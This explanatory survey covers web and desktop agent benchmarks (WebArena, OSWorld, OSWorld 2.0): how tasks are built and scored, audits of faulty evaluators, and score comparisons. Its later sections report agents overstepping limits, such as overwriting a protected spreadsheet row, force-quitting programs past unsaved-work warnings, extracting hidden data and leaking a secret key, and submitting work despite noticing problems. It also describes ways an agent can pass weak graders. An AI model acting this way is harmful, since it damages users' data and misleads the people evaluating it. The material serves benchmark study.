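A live benchmark also changes after its release. Xue and colleagues promised to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, which keeps the set usable but means that scores from different dates may cover different tasks. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) used a 590-task subset of WebVoyager because changes to the sites had made some tasks obsolete. *RMSWeb* (2026), a paper on training web agents, ran all its models within the same period and used GPT-4o as the judge. The shared period makes comparisons among those models fairer, but not comparisons with scores from other papers.

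Websites also treat visitors differently. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on live sites, reaching 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, and had to deal with pop-ups, redirects, bot detection and network failures. *Back to Basics* (2026) found that bot checks became more frequent as more requests came from one address, so it left two minutes between runs on the same site. Nine of the benchmark's websites still blocked its network.

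That team removed blocked and outdated tasks from both live benchmarks. On WebVoyager, this raised one agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%. The judge had passed 17 of the 107 removed tasks, so either it was too lenient or some of those tasks were still possible. On Online-Mind2Web, removing 20 of the 300 tasks raised the score only from 25.7% to 26.1%, because the agent failed most of the tasks either way. Leaving those 20 tasks in would lower a stronger agent's score more. If they were impossible from that team's network, no agent running there could score above 93.3% on the full set. Hark and Yutori submitted higher results from their own networks.

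## WebArena and VisualWebArena

WebArena, released in July 2023, gives each research team its own working copies of several websites, to avoid the drawbacks of saved pages and live sites. The agent can take any route through them, and a program then checks whether it completed the task. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that these checks reject a good deal of correct work and accept some wrong answers. These errors matter more as scores rise.

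### Websites that a team can reset

Zhou and colleagues decided what to build by sorting about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. Four kinds of site stood out. The team built one of each from open-source software and filled them with data, most of it from real sites:

- The shop, OneStopShop, has about 90,000 products with prices, options and reviews.
- The forum, modelled on Reddit, has 95 communities and 127,390 posts.
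- The GitLab site, where programmers store code and review each other's changes, has 300 projects.
- The content-management system is the back office of an online store, where the owner edits products and runs sales reports.

The agent can also use a map of the northeastern United States, a calculator, a scratchpad, an offline copy of English Wikipedia and the manuals for some of the software. Some tasks need several of these. One asks for a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums, so the agent has to find the museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map and write the route into a file on GitLab.

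The agent starts logged in as a user with a history. The shopper, for example, has placed more than 35 orders over two years. This allows requests such as "When was the last time I bought shampoo", which the agent can answer only by looking through the account's orders.

Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that contains the site's code, its database and the other software it needs. After a task that changes a site, the team deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes a few seconds to a minute.

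Zhou and colleagues created WebArena's 812 tasks by filling in the blanks in 241 templates. One template asks the agent to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another. Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. Copying one named project on GitLab takes a few clicks, while copying all of Facebook's projects requires repeating them for each project. GPT-4 completed every version of only four of the 61 templates the team analysed.

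Some tasks are impossible on purpose. One asks for OneStopShop's contact number, which the site doesn't give, and the correct response is "N/A".

### Four ways to score a task

If the task is a question, the evaluator compares the agent's answer $\hat{a}$ with a reference answer $a^*$ in one of three ways:

- Exact match gives 1 point only if $\hat{a}$ and $a^*$ are identical. Asked which customer has cancelled the most orders, the agent must answer "Samantha Jones" and nothing else.
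- Must include gives 1 point if $a^*$ appears anywhere in $\hat{a}$. If the task asks for a customer's name and email address, the evaluator looks for each of them and ignores the rest of the answer.
- Fuzzy match asks GPT-4 whether the two answers mean the same thing. It accepts "2 hour 58 minutes" for "2h58min". GPT-4 can reply "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" earns the point.

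The fourth method is for tasks that require the agent to reach a certain page or change something on a site. A short program retrieves the relevant content by querying the database, calling the site's API or reading part of a page. It then applies "exact match" or "must include" to that content.

Unlike Mind2Web's scoring, none of these methods compares the agent's clicks with a recorded path.

### A question for the "nyc" forum

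One task asks the agent to post a question about "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent might complete it like this:

1. It searches the forum site for New York and opens the community called "nyc".
2. It opens the form for a new post.
3. It types a title and the question, then submits the form.
4. It declares the task finished.

The evaluator then takes over:

1. It looks up the address of the latest post.
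2. It checks that the address contains "/f/nyc", which shows that the post is in the right community.
3. It opens the post and reads the text.
4. It checks that the text contains "a car in NYC".

The score is the product of the two checks:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{“/f/nyc”} \subseteq \text{address}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{“a car in NYC”} \subseteq \text{text}]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\subseteq$ means "appears in". An agent scores 1 if it posts "Do I need a car in NYC?" in the right community, and 0 if it posts the same words in a community about Boston.

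The phrase check is a proxy for the post's meaning, so it can reject a correct post or accept a wrong one. "Should I bring my car to New York City?" would fail even though it is the question the user wanted answered, while an advertisement that read "Selling a car in NYC" would pass.

The evaluator also checks only the post. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that WebArena's checks cover only the part of the site the task concerns. The agent would still get full marks if it had deleted one of the user's old posts along the way.

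### The first scores and a costly hint

Zhou and colleagues gave three language models the accessibility tree, two worked examples and up to 30 actions per task. GPT-4 did best, completing 14.41% of the tasks.

For comparison, five computer science students attempted one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24%, taking 110 seconds on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the request (for example, giving a travel distance instead of a travel time), giving an incomplete answer, or leaving the work unfinished. With only 170 tasks, their success rate is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

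GPT-4 scored 14.41% with a revised prompt. The original prompt also told the agent to answer "N/A" if it believed the task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 rejected 54.9% of the feasible tasks as impossible and scored 11.70% overall.

The published percentages also show how many tasks the hint gained and lost. If $u$ is the share of impossible tasks, then GPT-4's results with the hint give

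$$8.63\,(1-u) + 77.78\,u = 11.70$$

so $u$ is about 4.4%, or 36 of the 812 tasks. The counts below follow from that.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Feasible tasks completed | Impossible tasks recognised | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 67 of 776 (8.63%) | 28 of 36 (77.78%) | 95 of 812 (11.70%) |
| Without the hint | 101 of 776 (13.02%) | 16 of 36 (44.44%) | 117 of 812 (14.41%) |

GPT-4 completed 34 more feasible tasks when the one-sentence hint was removed, but recognised 12 fewer impossible ones. The students had the same hint and recognised every impossible task in their sample, so the hint was reasonable. GPT-4 in 2023 was bad at distinguishing tasks it couldn't do from tasks nobody could do. GPT-3.5, by contrast, recognised only 8.33% of the impossible tasks without the hint, and often invented an answer, repeated invalid actions or ran out of steps.

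Because of the 36 impossible tasks, an agent that answers "N/A" to everything scores 4.4%. The weakest model in the first tests, a version of Google's PaLM 2, scored 5.05%.

### Tasks that depend on images

The first WebArena agents used only text, and most tasks on these sites can be done that way. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds 532 longer tasks on four of the same sites. Only 12 of them require a screenshot, so a benchmark like this can't test whether an agent understands images.

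Koh, Lo and colleagues designed VisualWebArena, released in January 2024, to test that. It keeps the self-hosted sites and the checks on the outcome, adds a site for classified advertisements, and asks for things the agent can find only by looking at images. For example, a shopper might want window shades in the same colour as the sofa in a photograph. If the listings don't name the colour, the accessibility tree doesn't help, and the agent has to compare the product pictures with the photograph.

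*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) says that VisualWebArena scores agents with a mix of checks on answers, URLs and page content, as WebArena does, but also requires visual evidence. Errors in interpreting images can therefore also produce wrong scores.

### From 14% to 70%, and back to 31%

Scores on WebArena rose quickly after 2023. GPT-4o scored 42.8% in tests by Miyai and colleagues, but no more than 6.8% on their own longer tasks, which require the agent to remember and add up information from many pages. GPT-5 scored 48.3% on those tasks in BrowserGym, an open-source harness, while people scored 50.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored similarly on the original WebArena in the same harness. Miyai and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the benchmark, which limit the scores of both strong and weak models.

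In October 2025, Andreux and colleagues at H Company reported a score of 69.6% on WebArena for Surfer 2, an agent that combines several models. OpenAI's o3 plans the task and assigns subtasks, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out using screenshots. A smaller model finds the coordinates for each click, and o3 checks the proposed answer before the run can end. Surfer 2 did better on the forum (77%) than on the shopping sites (58%).

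*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower result for GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks that makes repeated testing cheaper, including tests of RL-trained agents. After each action, the harness had the model analyse the result and update a written memory. In some runs, the model also received a short guide with useful routes and checks for the task.

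| System | Version of the benchmark | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | WebArena, 812 tasks | Accessibility tree, up to 30 actions | 14.41% |
| Surfer 2, October 2025 | WebArena, 812 tasks, revised by H Company | Screenshots, planner, answer checker, extra prompts by type of site | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5, October 2026 | WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks | Simplified page code, written memory, up to 25 actions | 26.06% |
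| GPT-5.5, October 2026 | WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks | The same, with guides | 30.91% |

GPT-5.5 is newer than any model in Surfer 2, so weaker models can't explain the gap. The two tests used different tasks, but the harness probably accounts for much of the gap. Surfer 2's planner could take 20 steps and its browsing model 50, and its answer checker could make the agent continue working. GPT-5.5 could take at most 25 actions. Gan and colleagues reviewed 102 of its failures and found that in 32 of them the agent mainly scrolled up and down without finding new information. Another nine occurred mainly because the agent wrote actions that the harness could not execute.

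Other results show the effect of the harness. Adding the written memory raised the number of tasks the small model Qwen3.5 9B completed from 23 to 31, without training. Andreux and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of a prompt could move accuracy by 5 to 10% in their tests. A WebArena score therefore describes a model together with its harness and prompts, so the GPT-5.5 figures are weak evidence of what that model could do in a better harness.

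Surfer 2 also completed 84.9% of the tasks in at least one of ten attempts. Andreux and colleagues describe this as better than human performance, but the students had only one attempt each. In this test, the benchmark's evaluator identified which attempts had worked, and someone using the agent would need another way to do that.

### Correct work that the evaluator fails

To estimate the highest score an agent could reach, Miyai and colleagues set aside the map tasks and looked at the other 684. They reviewed by hand the 229 tasks that agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all failed, and judged about 134 of them faulty. In 75 the reference answer was wrong or the request was ambiguous, and in 59 the scoring was wrong.

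One of the faulty tasks asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that this can't be done, because the shop doesn't sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating was marked as failing. A typical scoring fault is to require an exact match without telling the agent to give only the answer, so a correct reply in a full sentence scores zero.

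If no agent can pass the 134 faulty tasks, the highest possible score is $(684 - 134)/684$, or about 80%. Miyai and colleagues were promoting a replacement for WebArena, so they had reason to look hard for faults, but other researchers had already documented some of the same errors. H Company also changed the benchmark's implementation and corrected what it considered inconsistencies in the evaluation, so Surfer 2's 69.6% is not strictly a score on the 2023 version.

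Miyai and colleagues report that the map's searches for places have returned no results since April 2025. Even when the map worked, it could find "cafe near NYU" but not "Starbucks near NYU", because it only recognised types of place before "near". The map accounts for 128 of the 812 tasks. With a broken map and the original labels, an agent could complete at most 550 tasks, or 68%, plus any map questions it could answer from memory.

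In July 2026, Dong and colleagues took 150 published attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and checked whether each score was right. Two language models from different companies judged every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

For WebArena, 5 of the 23 failure verdicts were wrong. In one case, the evaluator rejected the agent's correct list of five single-book recommendations from the top ten posts in the books forum. For VisualWebArena, 3 of 23 were wrong and another 2 were unclear from the recorded evidence. WorkArena, a business-software benchmark that checks database records and fields, had no wrong verdicts among 24.

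These samples are small. Five out of 23 is 21.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 42%. Still, the audit suggests that the errors are not rare.

In a larger October 2026 audit, Gan and colleagues reviewed every failed GPT-5.5 run under four combinations of guides and step limits. They changed a verdict only if the recorded evidence showed that the agent had met the request, and they gave more weight to the state of the site and the screenshots than to what the agent wrote about its progress.

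| GPT-5.5 with written memory | Original score | After review | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guides | 29.70% | 35.15% | 9 |
| 15 actions, with guides | 29.70% | 36.97% | 12 |
| 25 actions, no guides | 26.06% | 34.55% | 14 |
| 25 actions, with guides | 30.91% | 38.18% | 12 |

The review added between 5.45 and 8.49 points to the scores. On the original scores, the agent without guides completed 49 tasks, but only 43 when it had more actions. After review the totals were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent drop came from the evaluator.

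In one task, the user wanted the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. The agent found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by its fourth step, but then wrote its final action in the wrong format several times. In another task, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but stopped without running the report. The reviewers still counted that as a failure, although the agent's memory recorded substantial progress.

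Between 8% and 11% of the original failures turned out to be successes, a smaller share than in Dong and colleagues' sample. The two audits covered different agents and tasks, and the estimate from 23 runs is imprecise, so their results don't really conflict. But neither audit included rechecks of the runs that had passed, so their corrections can only raise a score.

### Wrong answers that the evaluator passes

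Zhu and colleagues looked for cases where WebArena's grading accepted wrong answers. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Logan airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent reported 45 minutes on foot and 8 minutes by car, which makes 53, and the model judge accepted the answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge before relying on it, and it agreed with them on 39 of 40 answers. Of the 82 tasks that needed it, 49 had a date or a length of time as the answer, so they also generated 900 examples of each in different formats, and GPT-4 got all of them right. But those examples tested whether it could recognise one value written in two ways, with wrong answers picked at random. The tests gave little evidence that it could add two times together and notice that the total was ten minutes short, as the route task required.

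The text checks have weaknesses too. The "must include" check only tests whether an answer contains the required text, so an agent could copy out a whole page and pass if the right name was somewhere on it. On the impossible tasks, the model judge accepted an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A". An agent that does nothing therefore passes 4.4% of WebArena, which matches the share of its tasks that are impossible (36 tasks).

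Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2% overall. This is less than the 5.45 to 8.49 points that Gan and colleagues recovered, which suggests that the original evaluator is too strict on balance. But the estimates come from different agents, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable correction.

### WebArena-Verified and scores near 80%

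WebArena-Verified, by El hattami and colleagues (2025), is a revision of WebArena intended to fix both its tasks and its scoring. According to Dong and colleagues, its evaluator puts answers into a standard form and then checks for an exact match, taking the type of answer into account. When the answer should be a length of time, for example, the evaluator can convert both "2h58min" and "2 hours 58 minutes" to 178 minutes and count them as a match.

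This kind of scoring can correct both false failures and false passes. It accepts a right answer in an unexpected format and rejects 53 minutes when the answer is 63. It also prevents an agent from passing by listing every name on a page. It helps less with tasks like the forum post, which has no single correct wording. Because both the tasks and the scoring changed, scores on WebArena-Verified are not comparable with scores on the original WebArena.

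On the original version, errors in the benchmark make up a growing share of an agent's failures as the agent improves. Suppose a share $d$ of the tasks is faulty and no agent can pass them. An agent with score $s$ fails a share $1 - s$ of all tasks, so the faulty ones make up

$$\frac{d}{1-s}$$

of its failures. With $d$ at 20%, as Miyai and colleagues estimate, faulty tasks account for a third of the failures of an agent that scores 40%, two thirds at 70% and all of them at 80%. An agent may also do the wrong thing on a faulty task, so this is an upper limit on the share of wrong verdicts. But it does mean that nobody can take the 21.7% from Dong and colleagues' sample and apply it to every agent.

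An agent can still score above 80% on the original labels, even without browsing better. Most of the 59 tasks with scoring faults need an answer in a particular format, which a developer can ask for in the prompt. If an agent passed all 59, only the 75 tasks with bad labels would limit its score, and the maximum would rise to 89%. Repeated attempts also help, because the evaluator may mark a wrong answer correct on any of them. Format instructions and repeated attempts could both have contributed to Surfer 2's score of 84.9% over ten attempts.

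The human score of 78.24% is just below the estimated limit, so an agent could score only slightly higher than people on the original benchmark. Faulty tasks may have lowered the students' score, although Zhou and colleagues attributed half of the students' failures to misreadings and incomplete work.

Small gaps between agents mean little, even far below the limit. In Gan and colleagues' runs with 25 actions, GPT-5.5's reviewed score was 57 tasks without the guides and 63 with them. With the guides, 20 tasks went from failure to success and 14 from success to failure. If the guides made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time.

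## OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues released in April 2024, tests agents on a whole Ubuntu desktop with a browser, an office suite, an email program, an image editor and a terminal, whereas WebArena's agents work only inside a browser. The best score on OSWorld rose from 12% to over 80% in about two years, but most of the tasks take a person only a few minutes. In June 2026 the same laboratory released OSWorld 2.0, in which a typical task takes a person more than an hour. In the new benchmark's first tests, the best agent completed about a fifth of the tasks.

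### Tasks in a virtual machine

Each attempt takes place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The agent can delete files or crash software there without harming the real machine, and the harness can restore a snapshot, a stored copy of the virtual machine's complete state, before the next attempt. A separate snapshot for every task would take up gigabytes, so the harness starts from a general one and follows a configuration file that lists the files to download, the programs to open and the window sizes to set. This setup lets many tasks start partway through someone's work, with a half-finished document already on the screen.

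Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours preparing the 369 tasks. They took ideas from forums, tutorials and existing datasets such as Mind2Web. Of the 369 tasks, 268 use one application and 101 use several. As in WebArena, some tasks are deliberately impossible. OSWorld has 30 of these, and they are usually impossible because the user wants a feature that the program doesn't have.

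The agent acts by writing Python code that controls the mouse and keyboard. For example, `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies the selection. The agent can put these commands in a loop. It can also write WAIT, DONE or FAIL, where FAIL means it considers the task impossible.

In one task, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big to click on and asks the agent to zoom out a little. An attempt might go like this:

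1. The harness restores the snapshot, copies the spreadsheet into the virtual machine and opens it at 260% zoom.
2. The agent receives the request and a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.
3. It finds the zoom bar and writes a click with the right coordinates. The harness runs the code and returns a new screenshot.
4. The cells are now smaller, so the agent writes DONE.
5. The harness retrieves the result from the virtual machine and runs an evaluation function, which checks that the zoom level has gone down.

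The benchmark has 134 evaluation functions because a check written for a spreadsheet doesn't work on a video or a browser's cookies. They check only the final state, not how the agent reached it. The zoom check is also too lenient. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that an agent would pass even if it zoomed out to an impractical 10%.

### First scores and missed clicks

Xie and colleagues tested models with four kinds of observation. The numbered boxes in the last row are the same device that VisualWebArena uses.

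| Observation | Best model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | GPT-4 | 12.24% |
| Screenshot | Gemini Pro Vision | 5.80% |
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | GPT-4V | 12.17% |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes and a text list | GPT-4V | 11.77% |

An agent that answered FAIL to every task would have scored 8.1%, because FAIL is the correct answer to the 30 impossible tasks. None of the models that worked from plain screenshots scored that high.

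Students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. Their success rate was between 70% and 75% for every type of software. GPT-4 did best on tasks in a code editor and an image editor, where it completed 26.5%, and it completed only 3.0% of tasks that involved several applications.

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts and found that the most common error was inaccurate mouse clicks, which occurred in more than 75% of them. The model often described a sensible plan in its code comments, then gave the wrong coordinates. Most image models of the time had been trained on images with much lower resolution than a desktop screen, and reducing the resolution of plain screenshots made the results worse. The accessibility tree helped some models because it lists the position and size of each element.

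Numbered boxes don't solve the problem on a crowded screen. A spreadsheet may have hundreds of cells, each with its own box, and some actions need a precise point inside an element. A missed click could open another program or a pop-up that the agent couldn't close, or the agent might keep clicking near the target until it ran out of steps.

The agents' performance also depended on how windows were arranged on the screen. On 28 tasks that GPT-4V completed about half the time, moving the window, shrinking it or cluttering the screen with other programs cut performance by more than 60%.

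### The July 2025 repairs

OSWorld's evaluators had many of the same faults as WebArena's. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, describes how about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 reported problems.

Some tasks had broken because websites had changed. A speed-test site had removed the export feature that one task needed, and several shops blocked agents as bots. The team updated the checks, sent some traffic through other network addresses and replaced a few websites with similar ones.

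Other tasks could fail before the agent did anything. In one, the agent must insert a picture at the cursor, which the harness places on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If the document was still loading, those key presses did nothing and the cursor ended up in the wrong place. The harness now waits for the program to load.

The team also made the evaluators accept more correct answers. For example, a user might ask for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by an empty line. An agent can reasonably change the spacing of that line or leave it alone, so the evaluator has to accept both. Some tasks that the team had labelled impossible could be done with an extension or a second program. Where possible, the team changed the evaluator rather than the task, to keep old and new scores as close as possible.

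XLANG Lab concluded that building reliable rewards takes more human work than it had expected. This work also matters for training agents on desktop tasks, because RL reinforces whatever the evaluator accepts.

The revised benchmark is called OSWorld-Verified. In the July 2025 tests, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 43.9%, and the best system, CoACT-1, scored 60.76%. OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0%, depending on how many steps it could take.

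*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the benchmark's successor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5%. R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7% and Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%, both from the developers' own materials. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the maintainers' official results, listed Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%.

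These scores are above the students' 72.36%, but the students attempted the 2024 tasks, before the repairs. Unclear instructions or faulty evaluators probably caused some of their failures, so people might well score higher on the current version.

### How much of OSWorld needs a mouse

Epoch AI reviewed 361 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Most evaluations leave out the other eight because those tasks need Google Drive accounts. One reviewer classified all 361 tasks, and another checked a random sample.

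About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In roughly another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands or a Python script. For example, to fill every blank cell in a table with the value above it, a person would probably use the spreadsheet program, but an agent can edit the file with a script, and the evaluator will accept the result.

A higher score may therefore come from better programming as well as better use of the mouse. But programming alone can't explain Opus 4.8's score of 83.5%, because even if the model passed every task in these two groups, which make up about 45% of the benchmark, it must also have passed about 70% of the rest.

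Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, such as a wrong reference answer or an evaluator that checks for something the user didn't ask for. In one task, the user wants a rental car from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the evaluator also requires the pick-up and drop-off times to be noon. About 10% of the tasks rely on live websites, and these may overlap with the faulty ones. XLANG Lab has continued to edit tasks, so the number of errors may have changed. But if a tenth of the tasks were faulty, a difference between 86% and 90% would be weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

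The tasks are also short. Epoch AI cites an analysis that found the median task needs six clicks, key presses or text entries, and 5% of tasks need more than 50. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent could do an hour of connected work.

### Longer jobs and messages that arrive midway

Yuan and colleagues built OSWorld 2.0 from 108 longer workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as an original OSWorld task. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark. A tool call is usually a single action, such as a click or a command.

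One task is to submit an expense claim. The company's guidelines are already open on the screen, with the account codes and the rules for supporting documents. The agent has to find the receipts in an email inbox, the charges in a bank account and the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting.

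A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts about the task, which the agent can get only by asking. Only six of the 108 tasks test whether the agent asks the user, and ten include changes while it is working, so neither feature affects the overall score much.

The team built its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. This avoids the blocked pages and changing layouts that had broken OSWorld tasks. Most of the copies have new names, such as MailHub for email, so that an agent doesn't go to the real site by mistake.

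About 90% of the tasks came from annotators trained by the team, who learned the software from tutorials, documentation and practice. Only a few came from interviews with people in the relevant jobs. The tasks are therefore mostly careful reconstructions of professional work, and may miss difficulties that an experienced accountant or engineer would know about.

### Binary and partial scores

At the end of an attempt, the evaluator checks the final state against a list of checkpoints, 27.25 per task on average. For example, a checkpoint might test whether an expense claim has the right total. Programs do most of the checking, and a model judge determines 11.53% of the total score.

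Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the agent passes checkpoint $k$ of task $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. Each checkpoint has a weight $w_{ik}$, and the weights within a task add up to 1. For $N$ tasks,

$$\text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k w_{ik}\,c_{ik}, \qquad \text{binary} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_k c_{ik}$$

The binary score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score gives credit for unfinished work. If every task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent always passed 26 of them, its partial score would be 96% and its binary score would be zero.

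The partial score is better for telling weak agents apart, since most of them finish hardly any tasks. The binary score is closer to what a user needs. For example, the finance department may return an expense claim with one wrong amount, even if everything else is correct.

Yuan and colleagues gave each agent up to 500 steps and used the highest reasoning setting for the Claude and GPT models. With batching, an agent can make several tool calls in one step before it sees the next screenshot.

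| Model | Batching | Binary | Partial | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | No | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
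| Kimi 2.6 | No | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | No | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

With 108 tasks, a binary score of 20.6% has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points, so the ranking of the top few systems is uncertain. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score with batching, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks.

Because users also pay for failed attempts, dividing the cost per task by the binary score gives the cost per completed task, which is about $351 for Opus 4.8 with batching, $196 for GPT-5.5 and $52 for MiniMax M3. MiniMax M3 probably completed mostly the easier tasks, and a user wouldn't know in advance which ones those were.

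A higher step limit helped some models but not others. On the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, Opus 4.7 without batching completed 4.6% of the tasks with a limit of 150 steps and 13.9% with a limit of 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13% with either limit.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any task that takes longer than that.

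The calculation used above for Mind2Web shows why length could have such a large effect. If a single error ruins the task, an agent that gets each of $n$ steps right with independent probability $p$ completes it with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$,

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74, \qquad 0.99^{318} \approx 0.04$$

The same agent would complete 74% of the 30-step tasks and 4% of the 318-step ones. To complete half of the longer tasks, it would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

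This model comes surprisingly close to the actual results. Yuan and colleagues report that the leading agents complete 79% to 83% of tasks on the original OSWorld, where a task takes about 30 steps. With the same reliability per step, they would complete between 8% and 14% of 318-step tasks. Opus 4.7, which averaged 318 steps without batching, completed 13.9%.

The match is partly luck, because real agents can recover from errors. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and try again, at the cost of a few extra steps. Suppose it notices and repairs a share $q$ of its errors before they do lasting harm. Leaving aside the extra steps, its chance of completing the task is then

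$$\big(1 - (1-p)(1-q)\big)^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 318$, repairing half of all errors raises the completion rate from 4% to 20%, and repairing 90% of them raises it to 73%. Better error recovery can therefore help as much as more accurate clicks on long tasks.

Errors are not independent either. An agent that misreads the expense rules at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still submit the wrong claim. Errors also affect the number of steps, since an agent that keeps retrying takes more of them.

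Agents also struggle with short tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that, among tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, agents averaged a partial score above 70% on only 11.1% and below 30% on 44.4%. Some of these tasks require reacting quickly or looking carefully at an edited video, both of which people find easy.

### What the agents got wrong

Missed clicks were once the main problem, but Yuan and colleagues found that by 2026 the agents could usually operate the programs and write code. They more often failed because they lost track of a requirement, overlooked new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it.

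In one task, the agent must record approved purchases in a spreadsheet while new instructions arrive in the team chat. A message changes one of the rules while the agent is reading another request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

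Overall, GPT-5.5 used code, files or direct connections to a program for 78% of its activity, while Opus 4.7 used these methods and the visible interface about equally, at roughly 37% each. Working through code can be fast, but it can also skip rules that the program would have enforced. Yuan and colleagues based these figures on one run per model, so they don't show that either approach causes better results.

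Agents that rely on screenshots also have trouble with moving elements. On a hotel booking site, for example, a pop-up drifts across the page. The agent correctly locates its close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. The agent needs to react faster or predict the movement. Better image recognition wouldn't help, since it had already identified the button correctly.

No model spent more than 7% of its activity recovering from errors and repairing its work. Most attempts ended with the task incomplete, so the low figure probably does not mean that the agents made few errors. In several cases, the agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

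### Damage that the task score misses

An agent can cause harm while completing a task. Xie and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that OSWorld's evaluators did little to check for unnecessary damage. OSWorld 2.0 adds eight kinds of side-effect check on a subset of tasks and reports the results separately from the task score.

In one task, the agent uploads a project to GitLab. It can succeed and also publish a secret access key that was in one of the files. In another, the agent has to mix audio on a computer with only about 398 MB of free disk space. The agent noticed the limited space but downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, and the disk filled up completely. Neither case involved an attacker, unlike the prompt injection tests that other researchers have run in OSWorld's virtual machines.

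Yuan and colleagues also examined all 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In about 14% of tasks, an agent extracted data that the application keeps hidden from the user. In about 33%, an agent bypassed the visible interface. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice when an unexpected message appeared, and ignored the warnings about recovering unsaved documents.

These percentages count uses of such methods, whether or not they do damage. A user may want a spreadsheet edited with a script, and the original OSWorld gives full marks for doing it that way. But if an agent shuts down a program with unsaved work, the user may lose something the agent can't restore. To measure how often agents harm users, a developer would have to count the cases of damage.

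### Scores since the summer of 2026

Steel.dev lists newer results but warns against ranking them all together. The June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 have different tasks and grading, and some developers test only the offline subset.

| System | Partial | Binary | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI |
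| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | — | Run by OpenAI, August release, offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | — | Run by OpenAI, August release, offline subset |
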